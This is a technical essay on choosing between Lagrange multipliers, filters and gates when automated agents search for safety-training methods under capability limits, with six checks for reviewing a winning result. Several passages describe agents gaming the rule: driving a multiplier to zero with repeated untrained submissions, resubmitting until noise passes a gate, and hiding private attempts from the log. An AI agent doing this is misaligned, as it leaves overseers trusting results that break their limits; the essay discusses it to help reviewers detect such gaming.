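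*TurboEvolve* (2026) asks the language model for several different candidates at once, because a single invalid program can waste the whole call and the evaluation that follows. Xing and colleagues protect against a stuck run by dividing the budget among ten parallel runs and giving more calls to those doing well. With Qwen3-8B, the best version of this method raised the average score on the triangle problem from 0.68 to 0.87, although the standard error of the 0.87 was 0.17.

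### How much the agent should see

Exact guardrail values help agents meet the limit, because an agent that knows it missed by one point can try a small repair. They also let an agent that passed by two points trade those points for more safety, which leaves its candidate right at the limit, where noise determines whether it passes.

An experiment in *DeltaEvolve* (Jiang, Ding and Zhu, 2026) suggests that agents may not need exact values. In its program search, the language model sees earlier programs along with their scores, and higher scores are better in all five tasks. One variant hid the scores but still showed the model the best programs. Another showed the scores but picked the programs at random.

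| Task | Best programs, with scores | Best programs, no scores | Random programs, with scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimising unknown functions | 2.642 | 2.578 | 1.429 |
| Packing hexagons | 0.972 | 0.970 | 0.786 |
| Finding a formula that fits data | 3.265 | 3.179 | 2.576 |
| Solving differential equations | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.803 |
| Speeding up an image-processing step | 0.897 | 0.911 | 0.550 |

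Hiding the scores from the language model changed the results by less than 3%, while choosing programs at random lowered them by 9% to 46%. The scores still mattered because the search used their exact values to choose which programs to show the model. Jiang and colleagues hid the objective's scores, though, and a guardrail value may be more useful to an agent because it shows how large a repair has to be.

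A team could apply the same division to a guardrail. The search program would use the signed distance to choose parents, and the agent would see only a rough description, such as "well inside", "near the limit" or "far outside". On a 500-question exam with a standard error of 2.2 points, the agent would lose little useful information, because a half-point difference between two candidates could easily be noise.

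Rough feedback slows an agent that is looking for the edge of what passes, but doesn't stop it. If a training strength of 0 passes and 8 fails, the agent can try 4, then 2 or 6, and keep halving the range. Four such submissions would narrow the range from 8 to 0.5, though each would take a full training run.

If agents need precise feedback, the team can calculate it on one set of questions and apply the gate on another, so that luck on the feedback questions doesn't help a candidate pass. An agent that aims for a true score exactly at the limit will fail a plain gate about half the time, which gives it a reason to aim for a score inside the limit.

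## Choosing between a multiplier and a filter in an automated search

A Lagrange multiplier and a rejection filter can select different methods from the same candidates. Suppose a search has produced three methods, and a method may lose at most 5 exam points. The last three columns show each method's safety score after subtracting a penalty for every exam point lost.

| Method | Exam points lost | Safety score | Price 0.04 | Price 0.075 | Price 0.12 |
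|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| P | 4 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Q | 8 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.30 | −0.06 |

The filter discards Q and returns P, but no multiplier would rank P first. Compared with N, P loses 4 points and gains 0.20 of safety, so it ranks above N only if the multiplier is below 0.05 per point. Q loses another 4 points and gains another 0.40, so P ranks above Q only if the multiplier is above 0.10.

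Adjusting the multiplier doesn't help, because P still never leads. While Q leads, the loss is over the limit and the multiplier rises. Above 0.075, N leads, and the multiplier falls again because N's loss is under the limit. In the long run, Q leads five-eighths of the time and N three-eighths, which makes the average loss exactly 5 points.

### Dents in the trade-off curve

On a graph of safety against exam points lost, a straight line from N to Q passes through 0.60 at a loss of 4 points, and P is below it at 0.50. A multiplier can select a candidate only if no line between two other candidates passes above it, so no multiplier can select P. If every candidate meets this condition, the trade-off curve is concave, meaning that each further point of loss adds no more safety than the one before. Here the first 4 points add 0.05 each and the next 4 add 0.10 each, so the curve is not concave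 at P.

Everett (1963), in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, called multipliers "fail-safe" because any solution found with them is a true one. A multiplier of 0.04 correctly gives the best method for a limit of 8 points, and a multiplier of 0.12 gives the best for a limit of 0. But there may be no multiplier that corresponds to the limit the team chose. Brooks and Geoffrion (1966), in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*, say this happens in many problems of practical interest.

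The trade-off curve for a short list of separate methods will often have dents. If a method's loss and safety fall at random between those of two others, it lies below the line joining them half the time. A single method with an adjustable strength is more likely to show diminishing returns, so its curve is less likely to have dents. Dents also matter less in a long list, because some candidate that a multiplier can select will probably be close to the limit.

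The GLM search by Chen and colleagues had steeply diminishing returns, at least among the submissions with published refusal ratings. The winner had a safety score of 21.61, and its over-refusal rating rose by 0.036, which works out to about 600 points of safety per rating point. The best rejected submission scored 26.41 points higher than the winner, but its rating was another 0.824 worse, or about 32 points of safety per rating point. Any penalty between 32 and 600 safety points per rating point would have ranked the winner above both that submission and the untrained model.

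Some penalties can select a candidate in a dent in the trade-off curve. If the penalty applies only to loss beyond the limit, P's score stays at 0.50 and Q is penalized for 3 points, so any penalty weight above about 0.133 per point puts P first. Damping a multiplier has a similar effect during training. Ramirez and colleagues built a small problem with a curved trade-off where every fixed weight either ignored the limit or gave up far too much of the objective. An ordinary multiplier didn't converge, but a sufficiently damped one found the right solution at every limit they tested.

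### PharmAgent's one-way multiplier

*PharmAgent* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a multiplier in a search without gradients. A language model with fixed weights proposes new molecules, and other programs score each one on a target, such as predicted activity against a protein. Each molecule should also meet seven limits on properties such as molecular weight, how well the body absorbs it and its risk to the heart. The search can evaluate 1,000 molecules per task.

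Let f(x) be the target score and vᵢ(x) the amount by which molecule x breaks limit i, rescaled so that different properties are comparable. If the molecule meets the limit, vᵢ is zero. A new molecule replaces the current one if it has a higher value of

f(x) − Σ λᵢvᵢ(x) − (ρ/2) Σ vᵢ(x)²

After each round, the search updates every active multiplier using the molecule it kept:

λᵢ ← λᵢ + ρvᵢ(x)

The setting ρ starts at 1 and increases by 50% after each round that ends with a violation, up to a maximum of 100. Since vᵢ is never negative, λᵢ never decreases.

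This rule would find P in the opening example. Suppose one unit of violation is 5 exam points, so Q's excess of 3 points counts as 0.6 units. Q starts with a penalised score of 0.72 and becomes the current candidate. The update then raises λ to 0.6 and ρ to 1.5, which lowers Q's score to 0.27. P, which scores 0.50, then replaces Q.

After enough violations, the multiplier works much like a filter. The largest multiplier in the experiments reached about 1,815, which turns a violation of 0.001 into a penalty of about 1.8, while the target scores range only from 0 to 1.

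Shao and colleagues compared PharmAgent with five other search systems on five tasks, with five runs each. Their main measure is the best target score so far among molecules that meet all seven limits, averaged over the 1,000 evaluations. PharmAgent scored 0.7076, compared with 0.4602 for the best system that ranked feasible molecules first and 0.2859 for the best one with a fixed penalty.

These figures compare whole systems, and PharmAgent scored highest even when the searches ignored the limits. Its target scores over the five tasks totalled 3.92, against 2.86 for the next best system. PharmAgent also retrieves past edits to similar molecules, consults a database of known chemical changes and has the language model review each round. It applies none of the limits for the first 20 rounds, four of them from then until round 60, and all seven after that. The other systems were subject to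 all seven from the start.

The table gives the main measure for each system under the rules that Shao and colleagues tried. In the first column, the search ignored the limits, and the researchers checked its molecules afterwards.

| System | Limits ignored | Feasible first | Fixed penalty | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-GA | 0.3367 | 0.2536 | 0.2711 | – |
| REINVENT4 | 0.2723 | – | 0.2859 | – |
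| MOLLEO | 0.4145 | 0.4006 | – | – |
| ExLLM | 0.3121 | 0.4602 | – | – |
| SEISMO | 0.2994 | 0.3838 | – | – |
| PharmAgent | 0.5328 | – | – | 0.7076 |

Only Graph-GA, a genetic algorithm, was run once with a filter and once with a penalty. The two results were close, and both were worse than when it ignored the limits. Ranking feasible molecules first helped ExLLM a great deal but did not help MOLLEO, although both use the same language model. The benefit of a rule therefore seems to depend heavily on the search method it is used with.

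Removing only the multiplier lowered PharmAgent's score to 0.4781, barely above ExLLM's 0.4602. If this result is reliable, the multiplier accounts for nearly all of PharmAgent's lead, but Shao and colleagues give no uncertainty for it. The version without the multiplier also did worse than the version that ignored the limits entirely. Compared with the version that ignored the limits, the limits and the multiplier together added 0.175, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.30.

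The parts also depend on one another, since the drops from removing five of them one at a time add up to more than the full system's score. Removing the chemical database lowered the score further than removing the multiplier did, to 0.4146. The experiment is decent evidence that PharmAgent needs its multiplier, but it doesn't show that a multiplier beats a filter, because nobody ran PharmAgent with a filter instead.

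### What the choice depends on

When a limit is a requirement, Ramirez and colleagues suggest first asking whether training can be designed to guarantee it. Training can easily guarantee a cap on how far each weight may move, because it can pull back any weight that goes too far, but it has no similar way to guarantee an exam score.

A multiplier is a good choice if training follows gradients and the guardrail has a smooth proxy. A search over finished methods can't adjust the multiplier within a single run, so each update requires training another model. If each method takes half an hour to train and the multiplier needs ten updates, setting it takes five hours. The search could have applied a filter to those same ten models without setting a multiplier.

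A filter wastes more evaluations when more candidates fail. The larger searches by Chen and colleagues rejected 21% of scored submissions on GLM and 40% on Qwen. That works out to about 1.3 evaluations per passing submission on GLM and 1.7 on Qwen, which is acceptable. If only one candidate in 100 passed, the search should rank failures by the size of their violation, or penalize the excess as PharmAgent does.

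With a filter, an unlucky measurement removes one candidate from the search, but a lucky one can let through a candidate that should have failed and now wins. With an ordinary multiplier, later measurements can correct the effect of a bad one. PharmAgent's multiplier can't fall, so repeated noisy measurements of a molecule exactly at the limit would keep raising it. This didn't matter in the experiments because the property predictions were repeatable. A team that used the same update with exam scores would have to let the multiplier fall, or count only violations larger than the noise.

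A multiplier may also fail to produce a single model that meets the limit. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018) warns that on non-convex problems it may oscillate between solutions and never converge. In the opening example, sending five-eighths of requests to Q and the rest to N gives an average safety score of 0.675, well above P's 0.50, at an average loss of 5 points. *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* proves that such a mixture needs at most one more model than there are limits, so two are enough here.

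Whether this is an improvement depends on what the limit is for. Brooks and Geoffrion argue that if random mixtures are acceptable, the problem should have allowed them from the start. A cap on total needless refusals across a service might allow a mixture. But if every released model has to stay within 5 points, Q is unacceptable however rarely the service uses it, and the team needs a gate on each model.

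Finally, agents that can read the rule may exploit it. If the multiplier is fixed, an agent can see that a large enough safety gain will offset any loss. If the multiplier is adjustable and the agent's own submissions change it, the agent can also lower it deliberately. Suppose the multiplier is 0.10 and the step size is 0.01. Submitting the untrained model twice lowers the multiplier by 0.05 each time, to zero, and the next submission can lose any number of exam points without penalty.

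A fixed gate closes that loophole, though agents can still aim for the limit or resubmit a model hoping it passes by chance. It also keeps scores on a shared leaderboard comparable. Scores computed with different multipliers may not be comparable, so PharmAgent rescores its current molecule with the latest multipliers before every comparison.

### A penalty inside and a gate outside

A search can use both. The only protection for capability that Chen and colleagues imposed was the gate, but 63% of their agents' methods also added a term to preserve capability during training. One such term is a KL penalty, which grows as the trained model's output probabilities move away from the original model's:

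training loss = safety loss + β × KL penalty

The agent chooses the weight β, and the evaluator applies the gate to the finished model.

The KL penalty and the gate make up for each other's weaknesses. The penalty needs no exam questions and provides a gradient for training, but a given value of β doesn't correspond to any particular exam score. The gate checks the exam score directly but provides no gradient.

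The gate also makes the penalty weight easier to choose. On the smooth curve used earlier, weights of 0.05, 0.08 and 0.10 led to losses of 6.4, 4.6 and 3.7 points. With a limit of 5 points, an exact gate rejects the model trained with 0.05, and the search returns the one trained with 0.08. That model's safety score is 0.68, and the best possible score within the limit is 0.71, so three runs come close to the best score without anyone calculating the right weight.

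Agents often chose to include such a term, but that doesn't show it worked well, since instruction-following still declined in all ten reported methods.

*MadEvolve* (Li, Zang and Münchmeyer, 2026) describes a search in which a penalty protected accuracy at large length scales, which the objective did not adequately protect. Language models rewrote programs that reconstruct the early universe's distribution of matter from a later one. The score was the average correlation with the true distribution across all length scales. The search found programs that gave up much of their accuracy at large scales for small gains at fine scales. These programs scored well but were scientifically useless, because the signal of interest is mostly at large scales.

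Li and colleagues added a penalty to enforce a minimum correlation at large scales, and report that this effectively eliminated the problem. They describe a fix made during development, not a controlled test of the penalty. A penalty in the score can't guarantee that the final program meets the minimum, so a team that needs that guarantee should still check the program directly.

MadEvolve also tunes each program's numerical settings before scoring it, so that the search doesn't reject a good idea because of badly chosen settings. In its main experiments, it used gradients for this tuning but not for the outer search over programs. A safety search could similarly try a few more values of β before rejecting a method that narrowly fails the gate. Each run takes half an hour, so doing this for every method would take too long, but it is reasonable for a promising near miss.

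The inner penalty has to grow with the violation, unlike the flat one in the failed run that Xing and colleagues describe.

### Which method to use

| Situation | Reasonable choice | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Training follows gradients and the guardrail has a smooth proxy | Multiplier during training, then a gate | The model meets the limit on the proxy but not on the exam |
| The search compares finished methods | Filter | A lucky measurement decides the winner |
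| Very few candidates pass | Rank failures by violation or charge for the excess, then a gate | The search settles just outside the limit |
| Measurements are noisy | Plain filter during the search, strict test for finalists | All the finalists fail |
| Only the average over a mixture has to meet the limit | Multiplier | Some users get a model that breaks the limit |
| Every released model has to meet the limit | Gate on each model, whatever the training method | The exam is too short to detect a violation |
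| Agents can read the rule | Fixed gate that their submissions can't move | Agents aim for the limit or resubmit |
| The guardrail is a preference | Fixed penalty | Nothing sets a minimum |

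## Checking a result that lies close to the limit

A reviewer who receives a winning method and the log of the search behind it can run six checks, all illustrated below on an invented log. In this example, the team required a score of at least 57% on a general exam, on which the starting model scores 60%. Each submission answered 500 newly drawn questions. Each letter in the log stands for one trained model, so a repeated letter means the same weights.

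| Submission | Model | Safety score | Exam score | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 28 | 60.2 | pass |
| 2 | B | 37 | 59.4 | pass |
| 3 | C | 44 | 59.0 | pass |
| 4 | D | 71 | 50.8 | fail |
| 5 | E | 48 | 57.8 | pass |
| 6 | F | 60 | 56.2 | fail |
| 7 | F | 61 | 56.6 | fail |
| 8 | G | 50 | 57.2 | pass |
| 9 | F | 62 | 57.4 | pass |
| 10 | H | 66 | 54.0 | fail |

The search returned submission 9, whose safety score of 62 is 12 points above the next-best passing score.

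### 1. Report the slack with its interval

Submission 9 passed with a slack of only 0.4 points. The standard error on 500 questions is 2.2 points, so the 95% interval for the slack runs from −3.9 to +4.7, and the model could easily be outside the limit. The reviewer should ask for this interval for every guardrail metric, because a model can pass despite large losses, such as the drops in instruction-following that passed Chen and colleagues' gate. If the limit is relative to the starting model, the interval should be for the difference between the two models on the same questions.

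This interval doesn't allow for selection, which tends to favor models that had some luck.

### 2. Re-measure the winner and the runners-up

Next, the team should test the winner and a few runners-up on a larger set of questions that were not used in the search. Including runners-up gives the team a tested alternative if the winner fails. In the example, the reviewer tests the four safest passing models on 5,000 new questions each, which cuts the standard error to 0.7 points. The reviewer also repeats each method's training three times with new seeds.

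| Model | First exam | Fresh exam | Slack on fresh exam (95% interval) | Three new seeds | Safety, first and fresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 57.4 | 55.3 | −1.7 (−3.1 to −0.3) | 54.8 to 56.0 | 62, 58 |
| G | 57.2 | 56.1 | −0.9 (−2.3 to +0.5) | 55.2 to 57.1 | 50, 49 |
| E | 57.8 | 57.4 | +0.4 (−1.0 to +1.8) | 55.9 to 58.3 | 48, 47 |
| C | 59.0 | 59.1 | +2.1 (+0.7 to +3.5) | 58.2 to 59.6 | 44, 43 |

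Under the strict rule, with a 5% chance of error shared among four models, the pass mark is 58.6%. Only C reaches it. F is outside the limit even at the favorable end of its interval, while G and E are inconclusive.

The new seeds matter if the team plans to train another model with the winning method. All three of F's retrained models missed the limit and all three of C's met it, but three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. If results are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the one calculated from those runs.

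Data used to choose a method can't also confirm it. For their safety scores, Chen and colleagues took the leading methods for each failure and picked the one that did best on a benchmark the agents had never seen. They then tested that method with the Petri audit, which they hadn't used to choose it.

### 3. Count every candidate and every resubmission

The log has ten submissions but only eight models, because an agent submitted F three times. F failed twice before it passed. Over the three attempts it answered 851 of 1,500 questions correctly, or 56.7%, which is below the limit, so there was reason to doubt the winner before anyone ran a new exam. If F's true accuracy is 55.3%, it had a 22% chance of passing each time and a 53% chance of passing at least once in three tries.

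A count of attempts is reliable only if the log includes all of them, and an agent can keep attempts out of the log by testing its models privately and submitting only the lucky ones. Chen and colleagues' system makes this harder to hide because it freezes each method's description before any result exists, and the evaluator scores only the exact code that the monitor approved. Small gaps between counts are also worth asking about. In the GLM search, for example, the agents submitted 341 models and the evaluator scored 340.

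If many of the candidates are near copies, a Bonferroni correction based on the full count may be stricter than necessary.

### 4. Repeat the selection at other limits

The reviewer can rerun the selection with different limits and plot the best passing safety score against the limit. The existing measurements are enough for this, but the plot is worth repeating with the new ones.

| Exam limit | Winner on first scores | Winner on fresh scores (C, E, F and G only) |
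|---|---|---|
| 59 | C, 44 | C, 43 |
| 58 | C, 44 | C, 43 |
| 57 | F, 62 | E, 47 |
| 56 | F, 62 | G, 49 |
| 55 | F, 62 | F, 58 |

On the first scores, the curve jumps by 18 points between limits of 58 and 57, so the headline result depends on where the team set the limit, which was within the noise of the exam. On the fresh scores, the large jump moves to between 56 and 55. The curve is now fairly flat near 57, so choosing between 57 and 58 would make little difference to the result.

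The curve is less informative about limits far from the one the agents worked under. They were aiming for 57, and a search with a limit of 59 would probably have found something better than C.

In Chen and colleagues' Qwen search, small changes to the over-refusal limit of 1.005 would have changed the winner. The winning submission would have failed at a limit of 1.003, and at 1.011 it would have lost to a submission that scored about four points higher.

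In unlearning, the choice of limit can change a study's conclusion. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, made 50 unlearning runs and then tried to restore the removed knowledge with further training. This could undo only the unlearning that happened after the model's loss on material it should keep had risen by 0.1%. They argue that this explains why an earlier study, which allowed a 5% rise, found almost no lasting unlearning.

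However, Sondej and Yang found the 0.1% limit by trial and error, as the highest at which the pattern held. They held their own method to 0.1% but allowed rival methods 3%, because no rival achieved much under the tighter limit. A curve for each method would make such a comparison easier to judge. A later paper, *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026), gave every method a 30-trial automated search under the same limit on disruption, and repeated the comparison at other limits.

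Researchers can vary the other choices in an analysis in the same way. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) describes a re-analysis of a published study under many reasonable combinations of choices, such as how to scale variables. Only a few combinations gave a result similar to the original.

### 5. Look for bunching around the limit

If agents can influence which side of a limit they land on, their scores may bunch just inside it. Economists test for such bunching when they study rules with a cutoff, such as a scholarship for everyone above a certain test score. They compare people just above the cutoff with people just below it, which can mislead if people could choose their side.

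The standard test comes from McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, which appeared in a journal in 2008. It has three steps:

1. Draw a histogram with narrow bars, none of which straddles the cutoff.
2. Fit a smooth line to the bars on each side separately, giving most weight to those nearest the cutoff.
3. Compare the heights at which the two lines reach the cutoff. The test statistic is based on the difference between their logarithms.

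McCrary tried the test on elections to the US House of Representatives, where nobody can control the vote precisely, and found no significant jump at 50%. In votes on bills within the House, where leaders can count votes and make deals beforehand, he found strong evidence of manipulation. The test can miss manipulation in both directions. If teachers push some pupils over a pass mark and an equal number under it, the histogram stays smooth.

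The test needs far more data than the example log, which has three scores within a point above the limit and two within a point below. Even counts of 20 just above and 10 just below would not differ significantly. A non-significant result is also weak evidence that there is no jump at the limit. Fitzgerald (2024) repeated such tests with data from 36 publications and, in over 44% of 45 tests, could not rule out an upward jump of 50% at the cutoff.

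If the log includes every attempt and each attempt is measured separately, noise in the exam spreads the scores over several points. Scores may cluster near the limit, but their number should not jump there, even if an agent resubmits until it passes, because the log also includes the failed attempts. A jump suggests that someone saw scores before deciding what to submit or record.

A hump has at least two explanations. Suppose the agents in one search aim for and achieve a true accuracy of 58%, while those in another keep submitting models with a true accuracy of 55.5% until some pass. With 500 questions and a limit of 57%, the passing scores average 59.2% in the first search and 58.3% in the second, so the two look much alike. On new questions, the passing models from the first search average 58.0%, which is still within the limit, but those from the second average 55.5%, which is below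 it.

Scores on fresh questions fall in both searches because models with lucky measurements are more likely to pass the gate. The useful evidence is how far the scores fall and whether their average ends up outside the limit. With 20 passing models and 500 separate fresh questions for each, the standard error of that average is only about half a point. The scores don't show whether an agent meant to exploit the noise. To judge that, the reviewer needs the record of resubmissions and the agent's reasoning.

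### 6. Break the average into parts and test what the gate left out

In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026) describe a winning model change that did serious damage not visible in its overall score. They had an AI agent improve the part of an ecosystem model that predicts how much land burns. The model predicted too much fire in several regions that rarely burn. Lowering its predictions made them more accurate there, but could make them less accurate in boreal forests, which do burn.

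| Candidate | Global score | Change in boreal score |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive version | 0.6774 | −0.086 |
| Gentler version | 0.6767 | −0.004 |

The aggressive version won by 0.0007, which is within the noise, and badly damaged the boreal predictions. Srinivasan and Paragiri's remedy is to take the decision away from the agent. A separate program watches the run, and a second language model judges each serious candidate by where it helps and where it harms. The judge assigns one of five roles:

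- a score winner that fails when broken into parts
- a candidate that holds up both overall and in its parts
- a trade-off that repairs one part and damages another
- a failure that rules out a line of research
- a forbidden shortcut

In this run, the judge rejected the aggressive version and the program accepted the gentler one. The program can also restart an agent that has stopped too early. Srinivasan and Paragiri present this run as a single clean example and don't estimate how often such reversals happen. The judge and the agent both ran on GPT-5.5, so the judge may miss some of the same problems as the agent.

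In the invented log, C is the only model that passed the fresh exam. Its 5,000 questions divide equally into four subjects.

| Subject | Starting model | C | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 66.0 | 68.0 | +2.0 |
| Science | 62.0 | 63.0 | +1.0 |
| Maths | 54.0 | 53.4 | −0.6 |
| Medicine | 58.0 | 52.0 | −6.0 |
| All | 60.0 | 59.1 | −0.9 |

If training changed one answer in ten, the standard error for each subject's change is about 0.9 points, so the loss in medicine is real. The reviewer reads the medical answers that C got wrong and finds that many are refusals. The gate didn't measure refusals, so the reviewer tries 200 harmless medical requests that aren't exam questions. The starting model refuses 3 of them and C refuses 41.

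This check can find only the damage that someone thinks to look for. It can also raise false alarms. If a reviewer tests 20 unchanged subjects at the 5% level, about one will appear to have changed. The reviewer should list the subjects before seeing the results, or use new questions to confirm any surprising loss.

### The verdict on the log

The reviewer rejects F because it passed on the third attempt and then fell outside the limit on the fresh exam. The best model shown to meet the exam limit is C, with a safety score of 43 instead of the advertised 62.

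C meets the limit as the team wrote it, but the team shouldn't release it to people who might ask medical questions. The team first needs to decide how many refusals of harmless requests it will accept, then repair C or search again with that limit in place. B can't replace C yet, because nobody has re-measured B.

### How much of the budget should go to confirmation

AI agents left to themselves may divide their measurements badly between new candidates and re-tests. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) tested five language models in a simulated protein lab where every candidate's true value was known. The agent had 15 rounds of four measurements to search 160,000 candidates, only 7% of which worked at all. Each measurement had a random error of about 7.3%. The agent could use each one to try a new candidate or re-test an old one, and at the end it nominated a single candidate.

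The table gives results on an artificial set of candidates, where the best possible value was 8.76. Exploration loss is how far the best candidate the agent measured fell short of 8.76. Selection loss is how far its nominee fell short of the best candidate it had measured. The scripted rule re-tests its current best once a round and uses its other slots for similar new candidates.

| | Share of slots spent on re-tests | True value of nominee | Exploration loss | Selection loss |
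|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 1.04 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 1.02 | 0.12 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Scripted rule | 24% | 7.87 | 0.67 | 0.23 |

Every model did worse than the simple rule. The three that re-tested most had few new ideas for candidates. Giving them a list of ten promising untried candidates cut their re-testing by 18 to 31 percentage points, while giving them a summary of their own measurements made little difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro re-tested too little, and in 78% of its runs it nominated a candidate it had measured only once. Karim and Keon replayed its runs with the last round spent re-testing its top three candidates, but this recovered only about 23% of its selection loss. They conclude that confirmation has to happen throughout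 the search.

The best share of slots to use for re-tests varied between datasets. On two sets of real protein data, the best scripted rules used at most 1% of their slots for re-tests, because the leading candidates were far enough apart for one reading to rank them. On the artificial set, the top ten candidates were within a third of the noise's standard deviation of one another.

A search near its limit is more like the artificial set, because noise can easily reverse the verdict on its leading candidates. Two other differences are reasons to re-test candidates more than in this study. Nominating the second-best protein loses only a little value, but a false pass breaks a requirement. Testing a new candidate also took the same resources as a re-test in the simulation, whereas in a safety search each new model has to be trained before it can be tested. The models in the study had no tools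 and no memory beyond the list of their results, so better-equipped agents may do better.

*Constrained Best Arm Identification with Tests for Feasibility* (Cai and Kandasamy, 2025) shows how to divide tests among candidates when the objective and the limits have separate tests. As with the strict rule, halving a candidate's distance from the limit quadruples the number of tests it needs. Cutting the chance of a wrong answer from 5% to 1% has a smaller effect, raising the minimum number of tests in the paper's formula by about 76%.

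They also point out that a candidate can be ruled out either for breaking a limit or for scoring worse than a feasible rival, and that testing should use whichever is easier. In the log, once C has passed, A and B don't need a longer exam because both are clearly less safe than C. F does need one, because it can be ruled out only if it breaks a limit.

For a search of 150 methods, about the average in Chen and colleagues' study, retraining four finalists three times each adds 12 training runs, or 8%. If the four finalists and the 12 retrained models each take a 5,000-question exam, they answer 80,000 questions in total, compared with 105,000 in the whole search. If only the finalists that pass are retrained, and only one passes, as in the log, the total falls to 35,000 questions.

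The team can also use the distance to the limit to decide when to stop testing. If C's true slack is 2.1 points, an exam of about 3,400 questions has an 80% chance of confirming at the 5% level that C is within the limit. If E's true slack is 0.4 points, the exam needs about 94,000 questions to have the same chance. E is only four points safer than C, so the team would probably do better to put that effort into looking for a safer method with more slack.
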